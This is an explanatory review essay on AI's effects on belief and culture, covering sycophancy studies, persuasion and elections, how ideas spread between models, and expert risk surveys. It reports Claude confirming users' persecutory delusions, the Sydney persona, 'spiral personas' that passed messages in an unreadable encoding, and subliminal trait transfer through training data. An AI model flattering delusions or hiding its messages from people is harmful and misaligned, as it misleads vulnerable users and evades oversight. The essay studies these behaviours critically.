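The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. When a conversation risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it was most often because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. Claude rarely invented claims outright. In some of the worst cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof,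 with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. These users typically took each reply as support for a more elaborate belief and came back for more confirmation.

Conversations with a severe risk of this kind made up 0.076% of the total, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounts for about 40% of use.

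Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of them still held the belief. Users rated these conversations higher than average, but gave much lower ratings to those in which they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore notice the regretted actions but not the false beliefs.

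To see whether training on such preferences makes matters worse, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used a model of human preferences to select the highest-scoring one. This barely changed the share of harmful answers. So, at least in this artificial test, training for approval would have neither created the problem nor fixed it.

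These figures come from a company's study of its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. A version of Claude graded them, though its severity ratings were within one level of human graders' ratings more than 95% of the time. The true rate of harm could well be higher, since many people who regret a conversation will never report it. Other chatbots may flatter more or less, and they attract different users. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started sending ratings.

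Other evidence on delusions is mostly anecdotal. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. Of the posts they sorted into themes, 176 were about addiction, dependence and lost relationships, and 56 were about harm to mental health. People join such forums because they are worried or already have a problem, so the posts cannot show how common these problems are. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 Stanford study which found that chatbots often responded badly to users with signs of psychosis or mania, and could make a crisis worse.

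None of this establishes how often chatbots cause delusions. People with persecutory beliefs look for confirmation wherever they can find it, and some of these users would have found it on a forum. But other forum members may object, and they are slower to reply than a chatbot, especially at night.

Flattery affects a population differently from persuasion. A flattering model pushes each user further in the direction they already lean. If people start out evenly divided, the average opinion hardly changes, but the two sides end up further apart and more certain.

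### From one person to a population

A persuasive conversation can only change a country's average opinion to the extent that people have it and its effect lasts. If a share *e* of adults have the conversation, and it initially moves their opinions by an average of *d* points, and a fraction *k* of that effect lasts, then the country's average moves by *e* × *d* × *k* points.

The best long-term evidence on *k* suggests that most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with AI or with human experts five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on new donations. If one adult in ten had a conversation like this, the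 national average would differ by about 0.2 points several months later. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would stop responding to them.

Exposure is the other weak point. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants were paid to take part in a survey, and few voters would spend that long typing to a campaign's chatbot. In the 2025 experiments, though, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for nine minutes on average. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and AI swarms could start such conversations without revealing that they are AI.

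Everyday AI assistants already have a large audience. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who draft or polish text with AI in the hundreds of millions. The strongest measured effects come from conversations that few people have, and much less is known about the effects of everyday use.

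Even very persuasive AI might change little in an election between well-matched campaigns, because both sides can use it. Nearly all these experiments let only one side speak. If the two American chatbots had each reached the same number of the other candidate's supporters, their effects of 3.9 and 1.51 points would have partly cancelled out. The average preference among everyone reached would have moved about 1.2 points towards Harris, less than either chatbot's effect alone.

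This cancelling out fails if both sides, and everyone else, use the same biased model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt a debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. A shared bias can also be unintentional. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small but systematic bias can add up over billions of interactions, though it doesn't measure this effect.

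A small shared bias can matter more than large scattered ones, as a hypothetical election illustrates. A million voters each have a preference between two candidates, measured from 0 to 100, and those above 50 vote for the second candidate. Preferences follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so the vote is a tie.

- In the first case, voters listen to a million unrelated advisers. Each adviser moves one voter by 10 points, with an even chance of either direction. About 191,000 people change sides, but nearly equal numbers go each way, and the net change is typically a few hundred votes.
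- In the second case, all the voters use one model, which moves each of them 1 point towards the second candidate. Only about 20,000 people change sides, but they all go the same way, and the second candidate wins by 52% to 48%.

If each person's shift is a shared part *b* plus an independent part of typical size *s*, the average shift across *n* people is *b* give or take *s*/√*n*. In the average over a million people, the independent part shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the shared part doesn't shrink. Someone who studied individual voters would still find independent shifts far more alarming than a shared shift a tenth the size.

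Fewer voters would switch in a polarised country than in the example, because fewer sit near the middle. The example also assumes that the model leans the same way for everyone. A model that flatters each user pushes different users in different directions. The delusions that Sharma and colleagues describe also vary, so they can ruin lives without changing the result of an election.

### Elections and surveys so far

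There is much less evidence from real elections than from experiments. Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted AI disaster did not happen in the 2024 elections, which is consistent with a simple calculation. Even if the 7% of people who used generative AI for political news that year had all talked with a chatbot as persuasive as the pro-Harris one, and every chatbot had favored the same side, the average preference would have moved by less than 0.3 points out of 100.

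In the invented electorate, a shift of that size would move about half of one per cent of voters from one side to the other. That could decide a very close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would not detect it, because its margin of error is about three percentage points. The lack of a visible effect in 2024 therefore rules out a large change in opinion but not a small one. It is also a poor guide to later elections, because many more people now use chatbots. If half of all voters had that conversation, the average would move by about 2 points at first.

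Some evidence on ordinary political use is encouraging. A 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work suggesting that chatbots can shift political views without being told to persuade. Both effects could occur in the same conversation, since a voter can learn accurate facts from a selection that favours one side.

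Surveys of chatbot users could not easily detect such an influence, because people may choose a chatbot whose answers they already like.

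## Do ideas already spread and change through machines?

In a persuasion experiment, an idea passes once, from a model to a person. For AI systems to become hosts of culture, as Kulveit and colleagues fear they will, ideas must also vary, undergo selection and spread between machines. People build and run all the machines, so the useful test is whether a person chooses which version of an idea passes to the next machine. Researchers can rule out such choices in a laboratory, but on the open internet it is often hard to tell who wrote what.

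### What survives a retelling

Psychologists study how stories change by using transmission chains, in which each person retells a story to the next, as in the game of telephone. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) built such chains with an early version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result once more. They used material from five earlier experiments with people and ran five chains for each.

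When retelling texts, ChatGPT kept and dropped much the same details as people do. In a story about a married couple, it kept details that fitted gender stereotypes about 6 percentage points more often than details that didn't. It kept bad events 12 points more often than good ones, and social news, such as a student's affair with a professor, 32 points more often than matters like the weather. In product reports, it kept warnings of danger far more often than anything else. It mostly retold ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, as sinister.

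This is selection without a human editor, but the effect hardly builds up, because most of the change happened in the first summary and the next two rounds largely repeated that summary. The preferences also come from people, because the training text consists of what earlier writers thought worth repeating. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* treats the result as a sign that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory also operate in real human culture.

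ChatGPT's biases differed somewhat from people's. In the original experiment on stereotypes, people at first kept more of the details that broke the stereotype, and only later in the chain kept more of those that fit it. ChatGPT favoured the details that fit from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that attention, memory and the wish to communicate can bias a person in different directions, while a model's bias can only come from its training.

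### How a group of models settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whole groups, usually of 24 copies of the same model, instead of a chain with one carrier at a time. In each round, the program paired two copies at random and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its own last five rounds, and the instructions never mentioned a group.

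With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using the same letter, usually within about 15 rounds per copy. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when they had no history. To find out why, the researchers cut the choice to two letters. A copy that had just matched almost always repeated its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. After two rounds, though, copies began to favor one letter. Given one history, copies of one model chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Once a letter has a slight lead, it produces more matches, which lead more copies to repeat it. A developer who tested one copy at a time would have found no bias.

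The researchers also added copies that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of these dissenters, the whole group switched to their letter. It took fewer dissenters to overturn a letter that tended to lose anyway.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that any of this was spontaneous. They point out that after a success, the simulation's code narrows a copy's options to the last matching letter, which makes agreement more likely. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of such games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful move, but fewer predicted the outcome.

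In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked described the game as being against one partner. Following the textbook advice to stick with the first match would prevent the group from agreeing, because different pairs match on different letters. Knowledge of the game also can't explain why groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned a settled letter when no dissenters were present. The reply is convincing about memorised results but less so about the built-in tilt, which the researchers defend as standard for this kind of experiment and too local to explain the group's biases or reversals.

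So models can form a convention that nobody chose. But the convention was about a meaningless letter, in a game that rewarded only agreement, whereas most ideas spread or fail for other reasons.

### Pictures that drift to the same places

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, gave their models no such reward. One model drew a picture from a text, another described the picture, the first drew a new picture from that description, and so on for 100 rounds. The researchers ran this loop from 100 deliberately varied starting texts, each at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

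One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, then moved to people reading in a library, a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. By the end, the researchers could sort all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. They call the result "visual elevator music". Runs with 16 pairings of other models also ended in a few stock types of picture. The model that described the pictures affected how far the content moved in each round much more than the model that drew them.

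A weak pull is enough to cause this. If 5% of other pictures turn into lighthouses each round and 2% of lighthouses turn into something else, the share of lighthouses approaches 5 / (5 + 2), or 71%, whatever the starting mix. The influence of the starting mix shrinks by 7% a round, so it is almost gone after 100 rounds.

Hintze and colleagues overstate their result when they call the endpoints nearly identical. Some of their groups are as broad as "sports and action imagery", and their sorting method would divide any collection into groups. They also didn't have people do the same task, though they note that material passed along a chain of people drifts towards the familiar too.

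The pictures in these runs didn't compete with one another, so the loop shows steady change in one direction rather than selection. This fits Sperber's account of culture better than Dawkins's, because Sperber describes similar minds rebuilding ideas, and here the same two models did the rebuilding every time.

### Passing things on through training data

In all these experiments the models stayed fixed. Training is a deeper form of transmission because it changes the model itself.

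In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This did not work when the two models were built from different starting models. No person could have spotted the trait in the numbers, so this is the clearest case of transmission that human readers cannot filter. But the researchers chose the trait and did the training, and the preference for owls did not have to compete with another preference.

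Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a less selective effect, model collapse, in 2024. If developers train each model on the output of the one before, rare material disappears first, and later models produce an ever narrower range. Hintze and colleagues call this loss inevitable, but other researchers reply that it depends on developers discarding the older data. In practice, new text is added to the existing human text.

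A toy calculation shows why this matters. Let *D* be the chance that two texts picked at random give different explanations of, say, inflation. Suppose each model copies the proportions in its training data exactly and writes *n* new texts.

- If the new texts replace the old ones, *D* shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per generation. With *n* at 100, only 37% of it remains after 100 generations, and in the end one explanation is left.
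- If developers keep everything and add the new texts, the factor is 1 − 1/(*nk*²), where *k* is the number of batches collected so far. The losses soon become tiny, and more than 99% of *D* survives however long the process runs.

Keeping the old data protects against accidents of sampling, but it only slows selection by machines. Suppose two explanations start out equally common and each model favours the first by a ratio of 1.5 to 1. After ten generations, the first makes up 98% of the texts if new data replace old. If the data accumulate, its share is 69% and still rising.

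Fresh human writing could stop it, as long as the writers have not picked up the favoured explanation from a model. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues doubt that writers will stay independent in this way. According to their lock-in hypothesis (2025), models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, people become surer of them, and the next models learn from those people. This loop, which depends on people as well as models, reduces the variety of ideas and can fix false beliefs in place without anyone intending it. They tested the hypothesis in simulations and in records of real chatbot use. In the records, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT came out. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, so the drop is consistent with the loop but doesn't establish it.

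### Sydney

The best-known possible example of an idea spreading through machines outside the lab is Sydney, the volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Microsoft had not programmed the behaviour. Within weeks, Sydney's conversations appeared in news stories and social media posts, the sort of text that later models train on, and researchers could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo describes Sydney as a cultural strain that spread through this training loop rather than through people.

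But Sahoo also writes that users amplified Sydney by trying to bring it out. Journalists then chose the most alarming exchanges to publish, much as they kept the glue recipe in circulation, and researchers had to ask the other models to act like Sydney. Imitation on request shows only that a model has stored the character. The evidence would be stronger if models trained on text from after February 2023 took on the role unasked more often than similar models trained only on earlier text.

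### The spiral personas

People did more of the spreading in a case from 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that claim to have awakened, speak of spirals and recursion with near-religious devotion, and encourage their users to awaken others. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp increase from early April. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT-4o.

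Users spread the personas in several ways. They posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. About half of the seeds Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 worked. Users also kept "spores", records that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Some published manifestos partly so that future models would train on them, and some passed messages between two personas. One pair of personas switched to an encoding that most people cannot read without a tool, so the users who carried the messages may not have known what was in them.

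Lopez compares the harmful cases to parasitism. One commenter objects that people also spread religious texts because they believe them, and that someone who posts on behalf of a sentient being they think is in distress is showing misguided kindness rather than signs of infection. Lopez answers that the host's consent is irrelevant, since an ant with a fungus in its brain might be happy to spread it. The commenter has the stronger argument about prediction, because forecasting which personas will spread requires knowing what makes people want to spread them, and in that case people still do most of the selecting.

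Some of the similarity between personas may come from one model giving many people the same material, much as the image loop kept arriving at lighthouses, rather than from copying. Lopez reports that users were upset to find their "insights" in other people's posts, as if someone had stolen them, and concludes that the themes mostly arose independently. The timing also suggests a single source, since the surge followed an update to ChatGPT-4o and declined in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew that model for a few days. If the ideas had spread mainly by moving between models, the loss of one model should have mattered less. Lopez did find new cases afterwards, but gives no count of cases before or after.

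The essay *Persona Parasitology* uses the comparison to make predictions. It treats the copied pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as only a symptom, so a sincerely friendly persona can belong to a pattern that spreads by doing harm. If selection is strong, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. Traits that help the pattern spread, such as appeals for AI rights, should last, while decorative ones, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, should change. If no such differences have appeared by then, the essay counts that as evidence against strong selection, though it says they may take longer to show if few people are involved.

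### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to leave people out altogether. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

People were much more involved in Moltbook than they appeared to be. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that 404 Media found a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the forum's network, notes that Moltbook had weak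 or no checks on whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. The software wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, and the agent then decides whether to post. But a person can prompt it at any moment, so irregular gaps between posts suggest human involvement. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li calls autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li calls human-influenced. Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with agents that posted irregularly. The habit of writing about "my human" came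 from a suggestion in the platform's own instructions.

The labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at only a share *q* of its wake-ups scores √(1 − *q*). It has to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous, so many agents that no human touches will land in the middle group. A 44-hour shutdown in early February could also have caused agents to be mislabeled. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours, with five posts spanning the shutdown, would score about 1.2 unless Li excluded that gap. Regular posting doesn't prove autonomy either. The agents Li labeled autonomous typically posted about every two hours, more often than a four-hour cycle allows, so some may have run on their owners' scripts.

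Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the labels, because neither the content of posts nor the type of owner matched the labels. But the evidence from the shutdown is inconsistent. Li reports that irregular posters dominated the first six hours after the restart, but also that agents on timers resumed before their owners did. Li also takes the decline of the viral themes after the restart as evidence that people had been sustaining them. Yet talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the platform, fell by a factor of 3.9, while Crustafarianism fell by a factor of only 2.9. Li's evidence makes it very doubtful that these themes arose without people, but it doesn't prove that people wrote them.

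Agents did little to pass the themes on in conversation, whoever started them. About 91% of the posts and comments on the themes were new top-level posts, and agents returned each other's comments about 1% of the time. In the few threads that went deeper, the features Li tracked had a half-life of less than one reply. Earlier research that Li cites found that about a third of messages duplicated viral templates, but a single operator can produce such copies with a script. Four accounts that Li links to coordinated bot farming wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day.

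The best sign of selection comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents over the first month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. If no person was directing them, machines were shaping what other machines wrote. But owners directing their agents to chase upvotes would produce the same behavior. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers eight months and more than four million posts, and finds many of the statistical patterns of human forums. One would expect those patterns if models had learned to behave like forum users, but also if some of the users were human.

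### Which steps happened without human choice

The table applies the test to each case. "Yes" means the step happened without a person deciding which version went on, even if people set up the process.

| Case | Variation | Selection | Transmission | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of summaries | Yes, mostly in the first summary | Yes, with biases learned from human text | Yes | The stories and the request to shorten them |
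| Naming game | Little; the letters were given | Yes | Yes | The letters, the points and the rules |
| Image and caption loop | Yes | No; pictures drifted but did not compete | Yes | The starting texts and the models |
| Subliminal learning | No | No | Yes | The trait and the training |
| Training on model output | Yes | Yes, if models favour some versions | Yes | Which data to collect and keep |
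| Loop between users and models | Partly | Partly | Partly | What to ask, believe and write |
| Sydney | Yes | No | Possibly, through training data | What to provoke, publish and prompt |
| Spiral personas | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | What to post and paste, and where |
| Moltbook | Unclear | Possibly, through upvotes | Some, but it faded fast | Unknown for most accounts |

Only the chains of summaries show all three steps without qualification, and there the text hardly changed after the first summary. None of these cases clearly shows an idea that kept changing and competing among machines without human choice. Researchers could look for one on a forum like Moltbook the way biologists trace strains of a virus. They would follow the small errors that build up as agents copy a text, check that no human was writing the posts, and see whether some versions led to more copies than others.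 If the versions resembled one another but shared no errors, the agents had probably each come up with the idea independently because of similar training.

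## How serious cultural harm is beside other AI risks

Few surveys have compared AI risks with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the MIT and Queensland group behind the AI Risk Repository, is the main exception. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the repository's 24 types of risk would do in the five years to September 2030. The experts were most worried about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities, but they were nearly as worried about several kinds of cultural harm.

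### What the experts predicted

The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. They rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this first for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and then for a world where companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

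These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

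Two of the five overlap with cultural harm. "False information" means falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread by accident. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills that could cause mass harm, including persuasion and manipulation as well as weapons design.

Most other cultural harm falls under pollution of the information ecosystem (which the study calls "loss of consensus reality"), loss of human agency, and devaluation of human effort. None of these reached the top five, so each scored 3.44 or less. With mitigations, each scored at most about 3.1 and had a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12% for the risk with the highest chance.

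The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are. They rated the information sector, which includes publishing, film and broadcasting, among the most vulnerable. Arts and entertainment, which includes theatres and museums, typically scored only 2 or 3 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues think this is because it uses less AI.

The panel was an unrepresentative sample of experts. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The number who claimed relevant knowledge also varied by risk, from 127 for loss of agency to 51 for devaluation of human effort, with 112 for loss of consensus reality.

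### What counts as a catastrophe

Experts judged severity across ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, or at least $100 billion in financial losses. For harmful content, a catastrophe meant anything from the breakdown of a society to a global breakdown of truth and trust, such as civil wars or an inability to discern facts. For democratic norms, it meant global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, instructed experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

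This rule makes the financial threshold very important because it is much easier to reach than the others. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of world economic output. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, but United States government agencies usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By their standard, the financial threshold is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

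Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Some experts' comments show how this affects the results. To justify a high rating for false information, one cited scams that cost Australia about $10 billion a year and viral posts that might provoke trade tariffs. Another, commenting on unemployment, noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. People losing the ability to find out what is true is therefore only one way for false information to reach the threshold, and probably one of the less likely ones, so the 12.8% figure can't be read as the chance of that happening.

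The scale also has no category for loss of variety. A language could disappear, or a whole country's writing could become more alike, without directly affecting any of the ten kinds of harm. The definition of devaluation of human effort mentions homogenisation, but the published comments on that risk, which the researchers chose to be representative, are mostly about jobs. One is about deaths in self-driving cars, and none discusses homogenisation. The study therefore offers almost no evidence on how serious experts think a loss of variety would be.

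Risks with the same average score can also differ in how likely they are to be catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, as does a risk with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. In terms of deaths, the first would kill fewer than 100 people, while the second would have a 50% chance of killing more than a million.

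The chance of catastrophe is therefore a more relevant measure for someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes. On that measure, false information (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%) ranks clearly below dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%), although the intervals overlap slightly.

All these probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

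### What people worry about most

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list, without using a severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (chosen by 26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous capabilities for fourth place (21.6%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. In a panel of this size, the gap of about five points between first and fourth place could easily be due to chance.

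Cultural harm looks more serious when experts don't have to measure it in deaths, financial losses or collapsed democracies. The difference was even larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. One expert chose loss of consensus reality partly because it was already happening and did not depend on a speculative breakthrough. Another was concerned about pollution of the information ecosystem because it is hard to say who is responsible for it and people disagree about what is true.

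Public surveys rarely ask people to rank a comparable list of risks. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected AI to improve it. For the ability to form meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. Many people therefore expect the kinds of change under debate, but Pew did not ask them to compare these changes with a cyberattack or a pandemic. A person can expect a change for the worse without thinking it very important.

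### A harm in itself or a cause of other harms

One expert argued that a society without a shared reality would lose "the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". On this view, the direct effects of cultural harm matter less than how it weakens a society's response to other threats.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dangerous epidemic. A society with reliable shared knowledge fails to contain it one time in five, and a society without such knowledge fails half the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 2% in the first society and 5% in the second. The extra three percentage points come entirely from the damage to shared knowledge, but a risk register would probably list any catastrophe under epidemics, so a ranking based on it could understate the harm from that damage.

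Counting the whole 5% under both headings and adding them up would be equally misleading. Preventing the epidemic would prevent the catastrophe, and better shared knowledge might prevent it too, so the epidemic and poor shared knowledge can both be causes of the same deaths. Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but it would be 10% if all 18 were descriptions of the same event. The study did not estimate this combined chance.

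The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops a broader version of the argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock starts an irreversible collapse. Her main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, which make one another worse.

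The argument depends on whether the damage builds up between shocks or heals. The experiments on persuasion suggest that much of the damage to individual opinions heals, since most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappears within months. Institutions and skills may recover much more slowly. If a town's newspaper closes because readers get their news from a chatbot, the reporters find other work, and after ten years nobody in the town may know how to investigate the council.

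Accumulative risk is also hard to test. Any collapse will have many causes, and if no collapse occurs, a supporter of the idea can say that the damage is still building up. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how several moderate harms could produce an extreme one, but not how likely that is. Societies sometimes respond to repeated crises by building better institutions, so a series of moderate shocks could leave them stronger.

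Views of cultural harm differ on how much of it is indirect. People who fear for shared knowledge see most of the harm as indirect. The loss of a community's language is a direct harm, because the community has lost something even if nothing else goes wrong. Disempowerment would be both direct and indirect, since people who could no longer steer their culture would have lost something important and would also find it harder to correct any other mistake.

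It is also unclear how much of the harm to blame on AI. The expert who feared the loss of coordination cited the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic as examples of what disagreement can do. Disagreement caused wars long before AI existed, so these examples show how bad conflict can be but not how much AI adds to it, which the study was supposed to measure. Another expert complained that the questions did not make clear whether to rate all harm associated with AI or only the difference from a world without it.

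### Whether the damage can be undone

A small harm that lasts a very long time can outweigh a large one that people soon repair. Suppose one harm does 1 unit of damage a year and has a 50% chance of ending each year. It lasts two years on average, so its expected damage is 2 units. A second harm does a tenth as much damage a year but has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year. It lasts 1,000 years on average, so its expected damage is 100 units. Over the first five years, though, the expected damage is about 1.9 units from the first harm and 0.5 from the second.

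A survey limited to five years of effects would therefore rank these two harms in the opposite order from one that counted all their effects. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a longer period would have made the experts' answers much less certain. That choice is reasonable, but it means their results can't show whether a harm is permanent. No one has measured the yearly chance of recovery for any of the harms in this debate either. In the example, raising that chance from 0.1% to 10% cuts the expected damage from the second harm from 100 units to 1.

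Value lock-in is the extreme case, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that highly capable AI could make this possible for the first time. Rulers have always died, their successors have disagreed with them, and their followers have sometimes rebelled. An AI system could preserve an exact record of a founder's values, make copies of itself that check one another for changes, and enforce the values without human officials. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think institutions built this way could last for millions of years.

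The argument requires much more than a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. Someone would have to know how to give AI systems stable goals, and the resulting institution would have to be strong enough to keep rivals from replacing it. Developers now replace their models often, and each new model behaves differently. Several companies and countries also compete, and each may want to promote different values. It might be bad if one dominant style of AI shaped what people believe for a long time, but people could still end it.

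Lock-in could also happen without a dictator, through the loop between models and users that Qiu and colleagues describe. Developers might make this worse by training each new model's values mainly on the previous model's judgements. But a belief would become permanent in this way only if people stopped noticing reasons to doubt it or lost the power to act on their doubts.

Whether a lock-in is bad depends on what is locked in. Few people would object if the rejection of slavery became permanent. But every past culture held some moral views that later generations rejected, and ours probably does too, which is a reason to keep values open to correction even if most people are happy with them. The Delphi scale covers only authoritarian lock-in, so a society that kept holding elections but could no longer imagine changing its values would not obviously count as a catastrophe.

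### Slow harms and vague ones

Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, and that this affected their ratings. If so, the study underrates much of the cultural harm. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come in the next five years, even if the outcomes came later. Another wrote that overreliance on AI grows unnoticed and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Neither concern fits well into a question about how much damage a risk will do by 2030.

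Slow cultural changes leave people more time to respond. A town that loses its newspaper over ten years can start another, while a hospital under cyberattack may have only hours. But the extra time doesn't help if nobody recognises the change as a loss, which is what the theory of memetic capture predicts.

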